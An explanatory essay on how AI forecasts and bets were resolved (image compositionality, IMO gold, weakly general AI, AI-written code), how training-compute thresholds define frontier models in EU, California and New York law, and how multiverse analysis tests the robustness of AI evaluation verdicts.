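In January 2024, Surge AI repeated the test with two newer models. Midjourney failed every prompt. DALL-E 3 passed two, with nine good images of the cat, two of the farmer and none for the other prompts. It came close on the fox prompt. In one image, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people describing the picture saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. If the rule had let different images supply different details, these two would probably have given DALL-E 3 its third success, and Alexander would have won.

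Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90% for Yes, but the question depended on whether Edwin Chen was satisfied, and it resolved No. To forecast it well, people had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

By the end of 2024, the exact count mattered less. Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three successes, while a reader gave it four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Either count would have won the bet, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the agreed date. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on its first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball's color was arguable, but Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Without that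 prompt, the model would still have had four successes, and it didn't need the other nine images allowed for each prompt.

The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that result but not the conclusion that AI has mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He quickly found new prompts that 4o failed, including one with a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels, which it got wrong all four times. Alexander also published a harder prompt that the model couldn't draw correctly.

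Marcus's examples have the opposite weakness. Someone who keeps trying prompts until one fails will find failures in any imperfect system, just as someone who keeps generating images will eventually get a good one. The success rate on new prompts written by someone with no stake in the outcome would be better evidence for either side.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants needed 35 of 42 points for a gold medal, and two AI systems scored exactly that. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators graded Gemini Deep Think's solutions by the same criteria as students'. According to a researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI tested an experimental model in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. But OpenAI hadn't officially entered,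 and Maginative notes that the IMO did not grade its result.

OpenAI's model scored right at the cutoff, so it would have missed gold if a stricter grader had taken off one point. Requiring official grading would therefore have guarded against lenient grading in a bet on OpenAI. The requirement would have made no difference in a bet on whether any AI would reach gold, because Google's result met it.

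Other clauses did produce different outcomes for questions about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved Yes for the IMO, while *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No. A Polymarket contract on whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025 drew about $1 million in trading volume. In its last recorded trades, No sold for 99.9 cents, months after two AI systems had reached the gold cutoff.

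Polymarket's traders had good reason to expect No. The contract named two deciding sources, the AIMO prize and the IMO Grand Challenge, and the latter set out much stricter conditions. Its proposed rules require an AI to write formal proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify within ten minutes. The AI gets the same time as human contestants and no partial credit, and it must be open source and public before the first day of the contest. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one participant doubted that anyone was claiming to have met these conditions. Another noted that the rules had never become official, so traders were relying on a source that might never announce a verdict.

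Several systems met some of the conditions people had attached to an AI gold. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reports a result with formally verified proofs. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, reported that in November DeepSeek released a model with gold-level performance whose weights anyone could download. The *Seed Prover Announcement* describes a system that solved four of the problems over three days.

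| System | Result on the 2025 problems | A clause it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | 35 points, officially graded | Formal proofs |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Official grading |
| Aristotle | Gold level, formally verified | Open-source model |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Gold level, open weights | Release before the contest |
| Seed Prover | Four problems solved | Human time limit |

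DeepSeek's model would satisfy a question about whether an open model reaches gold level on the 2025 problems by the end of the year. It would fail if the question also required the model to be public before the contest. That requirement is useful because a model released four months later might have seen the solutions.

The creator of the Manifold market on public models had the same worry. In February 2025, five months before the contest, the creator clarified that a model counted if outside testers could use it, but a purely internal tool did not. After the contest, a trader cited a paper as possible evidence for Yes. The creator replied that the paper had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. People who already know the answers can steer a model toward them or, in the extreme case, paste a solution into the prompt. The creator relied instead on an independent evaluation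 in which no public model came close to gold. If the same prompting method worked on the 2026 problems with the same models, the creator promised to pay Yes bettors twice what they would have won.

In the comments under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, traders also disagreed about the number of attempts. One argued that an AI should submit only one answer per problem, as people do. Another replied that the number of attempts doesn't matter for formal proofs, because a proof checker can search a billion attempts for a correct one, whereas human graders won't read even ten versions of an ordinary proof.

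Before the contest, a commenter noticed that real-money markets gave AI about a 30% chance, while Manifold gave it about 70%. Another commenter suggested that the real-money contracts probably required an open-source AI. If so, the two prices forecast different events, and both groups of traders could have been right.

The private wager in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* dropped the open-source condition and named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as adjudicator, but Polymarket kept its two sources for the next contest. AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored a perfect 42 in July 2026, yet in August an unofficial copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* showed the chance of Yes at 15% to 22%. An unsigned commentary on the page attributes the low odds to the systems not having been official contestants. The choice of sources may be another reason.

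### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

A Metaculus question from January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, combines several tests into one condition. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a chatbot from a person;
- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader must work out what an ambiguous word refers to;
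- reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college admission test, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

According to a copy of the terms from Our World in Data (2023), the system must be "unified", so developers can't just connect a game-playing program to a chatbot. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game.

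Let $T_{m,k}$ be the date on which someone shows that system $m$ passes test $k$, with $T_{m,k} = \infty$ if nobody ever does. Leaving aside the dispute over what counts as unified, the question resolves at

$$T_{\text{yes}} = \min_m \max_k T_{m,k}.$$

The milestone date is the earliest date by which any single system has passed every test. A system that nobody has bothered to give one of the tests doesn't count, even if it would pass easily.

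In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed the researcher Ethan Mollick's view that only the Atari game was left. But the three reported passes belong to three different models: GPT-4.5 on the Turing test, GPT-3 on Winograd schemas and GPT-4 on the SAT. Counting them together answers a looser question, with the date

$$T_{\text{loose}} = \max_k \min_m T_{m,k},$$

which can never be later than $T_{\text{yes}}$. Without the Atari requirement, the looser question would already have resolved Yes on Mollick's count. The real question would still need one model with all three passes. GPT-4.5 could probably match the older models on the two written tests, but someone would have to show it.

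Whether a system has passed the Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows the weaknesses of chatbots can target them, so a pass against casual judges may not be equivalent to a pass against knowledgeable ones.

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI was still open in October 2025, with an estimated date of October 17, 2027. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* opened, the Metaculus estimate was October 18, 2025. One Manifold trader bet on No specifically because the criteria included an Atari game and required a unified system. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades public predictions, still listed weakly general AI as pending on August 15, 2026. By then, AI systems had earned perfect scores at the IMO, a far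 harder mathematics test than the SAT.

The question's wording could also allow a Yes too easily. A developer could fine-tune one model on exactly these four tasks, and that model would arguably count as unified, but it might be worse at everything else. The four tests were meant as evidence of general ability, and they are much weaker evidence if a developer has trained for them specifically.

### Ninety percent of code

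In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores the prediction as missed. Checking that verdict requires deciding whose code counts, how to measure AI's share of it, and when to measure it.

Suppose an AI company writes one million new lines of code in a month, 95% of them with AI, while everyone else writes 99 million lines, 30% of them with AI. AI's share of all new code is then only about 31%. A forecast that AI would write 90% of new code would come true if it was about companies like Anthropic, but would fail by a wide margin if it was about the world's programmers.

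The share also depends on which lines count. An AI model might draft 900 lines for a change, of which a programmer keeps 100 and adds another 100 by hand. AI then wrote 90% of all the lines written, but only 50% of those in the final change. Someone who wants to know how much typing AI has replaced could use the first figure, while the second better describes finished software. Neither measures how much of a programmer's work AI has taken over. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of their coding.

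The original window closed in September 2025. The ledger lists the forecast under 2025, which allows a few extra months. A later date would be more lenient, but it would change a prediction that was mainly about speed. A forecast that comes true a year late is a much smaller miss than one that is wrong by decades, but the ledger gives both the same label.

The ledger's "Missed" is the better verdict on the forecast as a public statement, because Amodei didn't limit it to companies that adopt early, and most listeners would take "90% of the code" to mean code in general. The best argument for a narrower reading is that he could see inside a company where adoption was likely to be early and fast. If he had that setting in mind, a fair test would use the records of such companies. A claim about Anthropic alone would need its own verdict, with a stated way of counting lines.

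Only five of the ledger's forecasts had resolved by August 2026, one of them as a hit. Counting one more as a hit would raise the reported success rate from 20% to 40%.

### Letter, intent and the choice of judge

AI Forecast Ledger departed from the wording of another forecast when grading it. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and said that people should stop training new ones. The ledger graded this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't test whether deep learning did better than radiologists, since hospitals could hire more radiologists even if an AI system read scans better than they did. Two AI models agreed with the ledger's verdict. If they applied the same criterion, their agreement is weak evidence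 that the criterion was right.

Bettors set their odds by the written criteria, which is a strong reason to follow them when resolving a bet. Someone who bought No on Polymarket after reading the Grand Challenge's conditions would have a fair complaint if a judge later dropped them. Someone who read only the title would feel cheated by a literal ruling, but could have checked the rules before trading. However, following the written criteria makes the result a poor answer to the question most people care about. A newspaper would be wrong to cite a No on this contract as proof that AI had failed to reach gold level.

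The question creator's intent is more useful for filling gaps in the resolution criteria before anyone knows the outcome. The Manifold creator's February clarification used intent this way, while traders still had months to adjust. After the contest, every choice about what counts favors a known group of bettors.

That is also why the parties shouldn't judge their own bets. Alexander's lenient reading of the robot farmer gave him the third success he needed. Gwern's role was easier to accept because both sides had agreed to it in advance. Expertise alone isn't enough. One trader refused to bet on Manifold's "weak AGI" market because its rules required the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI instead sends disputes to its author and two AI experts. Three people then share the decision, although the author is still interpreting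 their own words.

Even a grader ready to concede a mistake can find a prediction's wording unclear. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed her predictions five months early because she thought one had plainly failed. She had predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. On closer inspection, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

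## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The European Union, California and New York apply stricter rules to the most powerful AI models, which they identify by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, and both states set theirs at $10^{26}$. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, used about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, so it is above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

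### How to estimate training compute

During training, a language model goes through text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each one from those before it. A prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. For $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is therefore

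$$C \approx (2 + 4)\,N D = 6ND.$$

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, mainly those that relate tokens to one another in long texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ with these included. The difference is about 6%, too small to move Llama across either threshold.

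Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in $N$. For example, if a model with a trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, below the EU threshold. Someone who mistakenly counted all the parameters would get $9 \times 10^{25}$, nine times the EU threshold and close to California's. That estimate is wrong because the model never performs most of those operations.

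Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Llama ran on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. If they averaged 40% of that speed, training would take about 67 days to reach $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The share is usually between 20% and 60%, and an analyst who assumed 30% for the same 67 days would estimate only about $2.9 \times 10^{25}$.

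Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose one method gives $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ for a model and the other gives $11.8 \times 10^{24}$. The ordinary average is $10.1 \times 10^{24}$, just over the EU threshold, but the geometric mean is $9.96 \times 10^{24}$, just under it. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets developers choose their method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

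### What the EU presumes, and when

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law then treats the model as having "systemic risk", so its provider, usually the developer, has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

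These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

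The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the law. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer estimates a model's total compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep tracking compute throughout the model's development, because later training by the same company counts toward the total.

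A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for example by submitting benchmark results to show that its model is well behind the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and promising good safeguards doesn't help, because safeguards manage a risk and don't show that it was never there. The result also depends on the date, because "most advanced" refers to the best models at the time of notification. The provider of a new model with the compute and abilities of Llama 3.1 405B would have had a poor case in 2024 and would have a much better one in late 2026.

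Asking for an exemption doesn't suspend the duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose request succeeds is free of them from the day it hears the decision. If the request fails, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold, so a provider that did nothing while it waited could have been breaking the law for months.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties start when the provider learns of the designation.

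### Which operations count

The guidelines start from a broad principle, that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They then list exceptions:

| Counts toward the EU total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
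| Training any existing models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model imitates |
| | Training helper models, such as the reward models that grade answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for training. Generating it can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and learning from it took about $10^{11}$. A rule that didn't count data generation would leave out more than 99% of these operations.

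For language models, the choice of which compute to count used to matter less. Erben and colleagues estimate that Llama's supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from examples of good answers, took only about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pretraining. A total that included only pretraining would be nearly right for Llama but about a fifth too low for R1.

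Reusing old models can create an even larger gap. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, into one larger model. Under the guidelines, the total is at least $2 \times 10^{25}$, twice the EU limit. Erben and colleagues had suggested counting only the largest of the ten, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. The total would then be $2 \times 10^{24}$ plus any further training, which could easily be below the limit. They acknowledged that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

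### A model just over the line

Suppose a developer spends $9.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations on pretraining, $0.5 \times 10^{24}$ on generating synthetic data, and $0.6 \times 10^{24}$ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The EU threshold is $10 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

| What counts | Total | Over the EU line? | Range with a 10% error |
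|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.2 | No | 8.3 to 10.1 |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 9.7 | No | 8.7 to 10.7 |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.8 | No | 8.8 to 10.8 |
| All three | 10.3 | Yes | 9.3 to 11.3 |

If the synthetic data is private, the guidelines require the developer to count all three, which puts the model over the threshold. Reinforcement learning counts under EU law because it changes the model's parameters. But if the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the total is 9.8 and the model is under the threshold. Read literally, the guidelines would let a developer avoid the presumption by publishing a dataset, even though the model would be the same. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text.

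The model is over the threshold by only 0.3, so smaller details can also decide the verdict. If the developer generated ten samples for each one it kept, counting only the kept samples would reduce the compute for synthetic data from 0.5 to 0.05 and the total to 9.85, but the guidelines require counting the discarded samples too. If 0.35 of the reinforcement learning compute went into training a reward model, however, the developer can leave that part out, which brings the total to 9.95.

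Erben and colleagues proposed that developers needn't track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. They argued that estimates are uncertain by about 20% anyway, so tracking smaller items adds work without making the total much more reliable. This is reasonable for a model with a total of three or thirty, but when the total is close to the threshold of ten, the small items determine whether it exceeds the threshold. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning make up about 11% of the total here, so the developer could have reported 9.2 and stayed under.

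A 10% error could reverse the verdict under any of the four counting rules, as the last column shows. With such an error, an estimate is conclusive only if it is below about 9.1 or above about 11.1. The guidelines accept errors of up to 30%, which widens the inconclusive range to between 7.7 and 14.3, still far below Llama's 38.

Developers round the compute they report to two significant figures, so this one would notify the Commission of $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The presumption applies only above $10^{25}$, so the reported figure alone wouldn't show that the model had exceeded the threshold.

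### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies train existing models further. If each had to meet all the original provider's duties, small changes would become very expensive. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Whether the presumption applies therefore depends on who does the extra training. Suppose the invented model totals 9.8 because its synthetic data is public, and someone fine-tunes it with another 0.5. If the original developer does this, the total rises to 10.3 and the presumption applies. If another company does it, the fine-tuning is only about 5% of the original compute, so that company doesn't become a provider. The original developer's total stays at 9.8, and neither company has to notify the Commission, even if the fine-tuned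 model is identical in both cases.

The verdict can also depend on whether a company knows how much compute went into the original model. The limit for modifying Llama is a third of its compute, or about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, so a company that uses $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations is well below it. If the company instead modified an equally large systemic-risk model whose compute it couldn't find out or estimate, the limit would be a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The same modification would then make the company a provider, with the full set of systemic-risk duties for its modified version.

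The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. Training on a billion tokens takes about 50 times as many operations for a model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. A fixed limit would put more of the burden on companies that modify large models. But the relative limit is very high for the largest models. For Llama, a third of the original training compute exceeds the threshold above which the EU presumes that a new model is among the most advanced.

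### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Synthetic data isn't on that list. If every figure for the invented model were ten times as large, reinforcement learning would clearly count and bring the total to $9.8 \times 10^{25}$. The model would cross California's threshold only if generating the synthetic data counted as part of the original training run, and lawyers could argue either way on whether it does.

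The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 therefore doesn't become a large developer until January 2028, regardless of what it releases in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute and had trained at least one frontier model, according to A&O Shearman. A frontier model had to exceed $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. New York amended the law in 2026, before it took effect. The amended version applies from January 1, 2027 and uses California's revenue test instead. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the revenue of affiliated companies also counts.

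Two invented developers that have each trained a model with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would trade places:

| | Compute cost | Last year's revenue | Original New York test | Amended test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded startup | $300 million | $50 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Established company with cheap chips | $80 million | $10 billion | Not covered | Covered |

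The old test depends on how much money goes into a model, while the new one depends on whether the company can afford compliance. Under the amended law, the startup still has some duties as a frontier developer, but its low revenue does not make its model any less risky. If a large company controlled the startup, it would probably meet the new test under the affiliate rule.

The amendment also changed the treatment of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out of the definition. The EU also doesn't count the parent's training compute toward the distilled model's total. A developer could train a parent model with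 $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, keep it private, and sell a distilled version trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$. The distilled version would fall below both thresholds unless the compute used to generate private training data from the parent pushed it past the EU's.

The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

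### Why lawmakers use compute, and where it fails

A company can calculate training compute from figures it needs for its budget before it trains a model, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Outsiders can also check the figure to some extent, because large training runs need many chips and cloud companies keep records of who used them. A high threshold spares small developers, since few can afford to cross it.

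Compute is also related to ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that models with more training compute generally predicted text better. The relationship is looser for particular skills. In one experiment they describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of mathematical reasoning after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Adding so little compute would rarely move a model across a legal threshold, however much the model improved.

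A newer model can be stronger than its predecessor despite being trained with less compute. OpenAI hasn't published training compute figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less, although it did better on most tests. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the pretraining stage, probably on a smaller model. If the estimate is right, a legal threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

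Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. Many models now do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. If a company lets its model reason ten times as long, the model may become much more capable, but its training compute stays the same.

Even a good threshold becomes outdated. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs take only about 18 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the EU's threshold and California's. More efficient methods are a reason to lower thresholds over time, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, but regulators' limited staff is a reason to raise them. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to $10^{26}$ operations, because the current one would include older models that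 probably pose no systemic risk.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

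Another option is a threshold that moves automatically, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the threshold would be $5 \times 10^{25}$, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. This would keep the rule focused on the frontier, but a company planning a model would no longer know whether the rule would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors trained and whether they reported their compute honestly.

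For now, a fixed compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must report to a regulator first, but a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. The EU partly allows for this by letting providers rebut the presumption for models above the threshold and letting the Commission designate models below it. California and New York have no similar way to cover a capable model trained with less compute.

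### When tests can't rule a capability out

A rule can instead refer directly to what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer tests the model for that ability, and if the results are inconclusive, a default rule determines how the model is treated.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Its safety policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters for dangerous requests about such weapons. Anthropic did rule the ability out for Claude Sonnet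 4, which it released on the same day under the lower standard.

| Test results | Safeguards unless ruled out | Safeguards only once shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | Stricter | Stricter |
| Unclear (Opus 4) | Stricter | Standard |
| Ability ruled out (Sonnet 4) | Standard | Standard |

The two default rules give different outcomes only in the middle row. Under the second rule, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with standard safeguards given the same test results.

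Which default is better depends on the costs of each mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, $H$ the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and $c$ the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

$$pH > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the burden of a precaution, a more than 0.1% chance of that harm justifies taking it. An unclear test result is therefore a good reason to take precautions against weapons that could kill many people. But filters also block some legitimate questions from biologists and doctors. And a developer that can't design a convincing test may never be able to rule the ability out, so a temporary precaution can become permanent.

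The opposite default, under which safeguards apply only once someone has shown the ability, also gives developers a bad incentive, because a company can avoid the safeguards by testing less. A company that must apply them until someone has ruled the ability out has a reason to pay for good tests. It may still be tempted to read weak evidence as reassuring, and Anthropic both wrote its policy and judged its own model.

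The EU's compute threshold works partly as a default rule of this kind. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the provider has to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, so the duties stay in place if the evidence is unclear. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for designation, and otherwise the duties don't apply. Publishing the invented model's synthetic data would shift the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission without revealing anything more about what the model can do.

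## How to write evaluation rules that small changes do not overturn

Vague terms can lead to costly disputes. In February 2026, prediction-market traders traded about $57 million in contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She danced briefly in the background of the halftime show and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe reports that Polymarket paid out on Yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. One Yes trader filed a complaint seeking about $3,700 with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US.

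Kalshi had defined the word and still ended up in a dispute, so a definition isn't enough. Steptoe recommends testing a draft contract on borderline cases, such as surprise appearances, before trading opens. A systematic version of this test also works for benchmarks and contests.

### Testing every reasonable version of a rule

1. State the claim and who will use the answer. "Agent A is better than agent B" might become "a company that gives each agent one attempt at its office tasks will get more of them done with A".
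2. List every choice that the claim leaves open, including the tasks, attempts, grader, date, source and tie rule.
3. Write down the options for each choice and sort them. Keep those that are reasonable ways to measure the same thing. Give an option that measures something else its own question, and delete errors, such as a backtest that trades on tomorrow's news.
4. Compute the verdict under every combination of the remaining options, leaving out combinations that contradict themselves.
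5. Report how many combinations give each verdict, and which choices change it.

Sometimes it is unclear whether two options measure the same thing. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) treats this as a separate category, and it is safer to report such results separately. Huang's sign-flip radius measures how far the mix of tasks must change to erase a lead, which covers part of step 5 for that mix.

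The method comes from psychology. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, called it multiverse analysis and tried it on a study of 275 women. The study had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The raw data allowed five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate a woman's next period, three ways to decide who was single, and six combinations of exclusion rules. Of the 180 resulting combinations, 60 were inconsistent. Only seven of the other 120 gave a p-value below 0.05, the usual limit for significance, and about six would be expected to do so if there were no effect.

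Steegen et al. also showed that a clearer question about relationship status would have cut the number of combinations from 120 to 40. The answer "dating or involved with only one partner" could describe a single woman or a committed one. Registering one combination in advance would have kept the researchers from choosing after they saw the results, but readers still wouldn't have known that most other combinations showed no clear effect.

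In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed a closely related method that plots the results of all reasonable analyses and then tests them jointly. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applied it to three findings, of which one was robust, one was weak, and one was not robust at all.

### Two uses on AI evaluations

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested every combination of three choices on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' answers. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination. A score above 50 favors GPT-4.1 mini.

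| Judge's instructions | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 53.45 | 49.36 |
| Original criteria, described as coding help | 53.87 | 49.92 |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 49.48 |
| Accuracy first, described as coding help | 53.09 | 49.74 |

GPT-4.1 mini wins in four versions and o3-mini in the other four. The split comes from the output format alone, since the other two choices move the score by less than a point. The verdict-only results in the right-hand column are nearly tied, because under the original criteria the judge called 43.5% of prompts ties when it gave only a verdict, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned first. There is also some reason to prefer the reasoning-first results in the left-hand column, because under the original criteria the verdict-only instructions also dropped the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for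 errors.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether the software around a model affects its scores on safety tests. The plan listed 29 open choices, and the main specification curve varied three of them in 18 combinations. One set-up, which splits each question into parts for the model to answer separately, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The effect was significant in all 18 combinations.

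The results were much less consistent for another set-up, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer. This set-up lowered the score by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of 384 exploratory combinations showed a significant improvement. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the question was more settled than it is.

AI agents can now produce many of the alternative analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) includes a specification curve that agents produced for METR's trial of how AI affects the time programmers need for a task. Using agents means the method takes less human work, though agents built on the same model may overlook the same problems.

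### Why a count of versions isn't a probability

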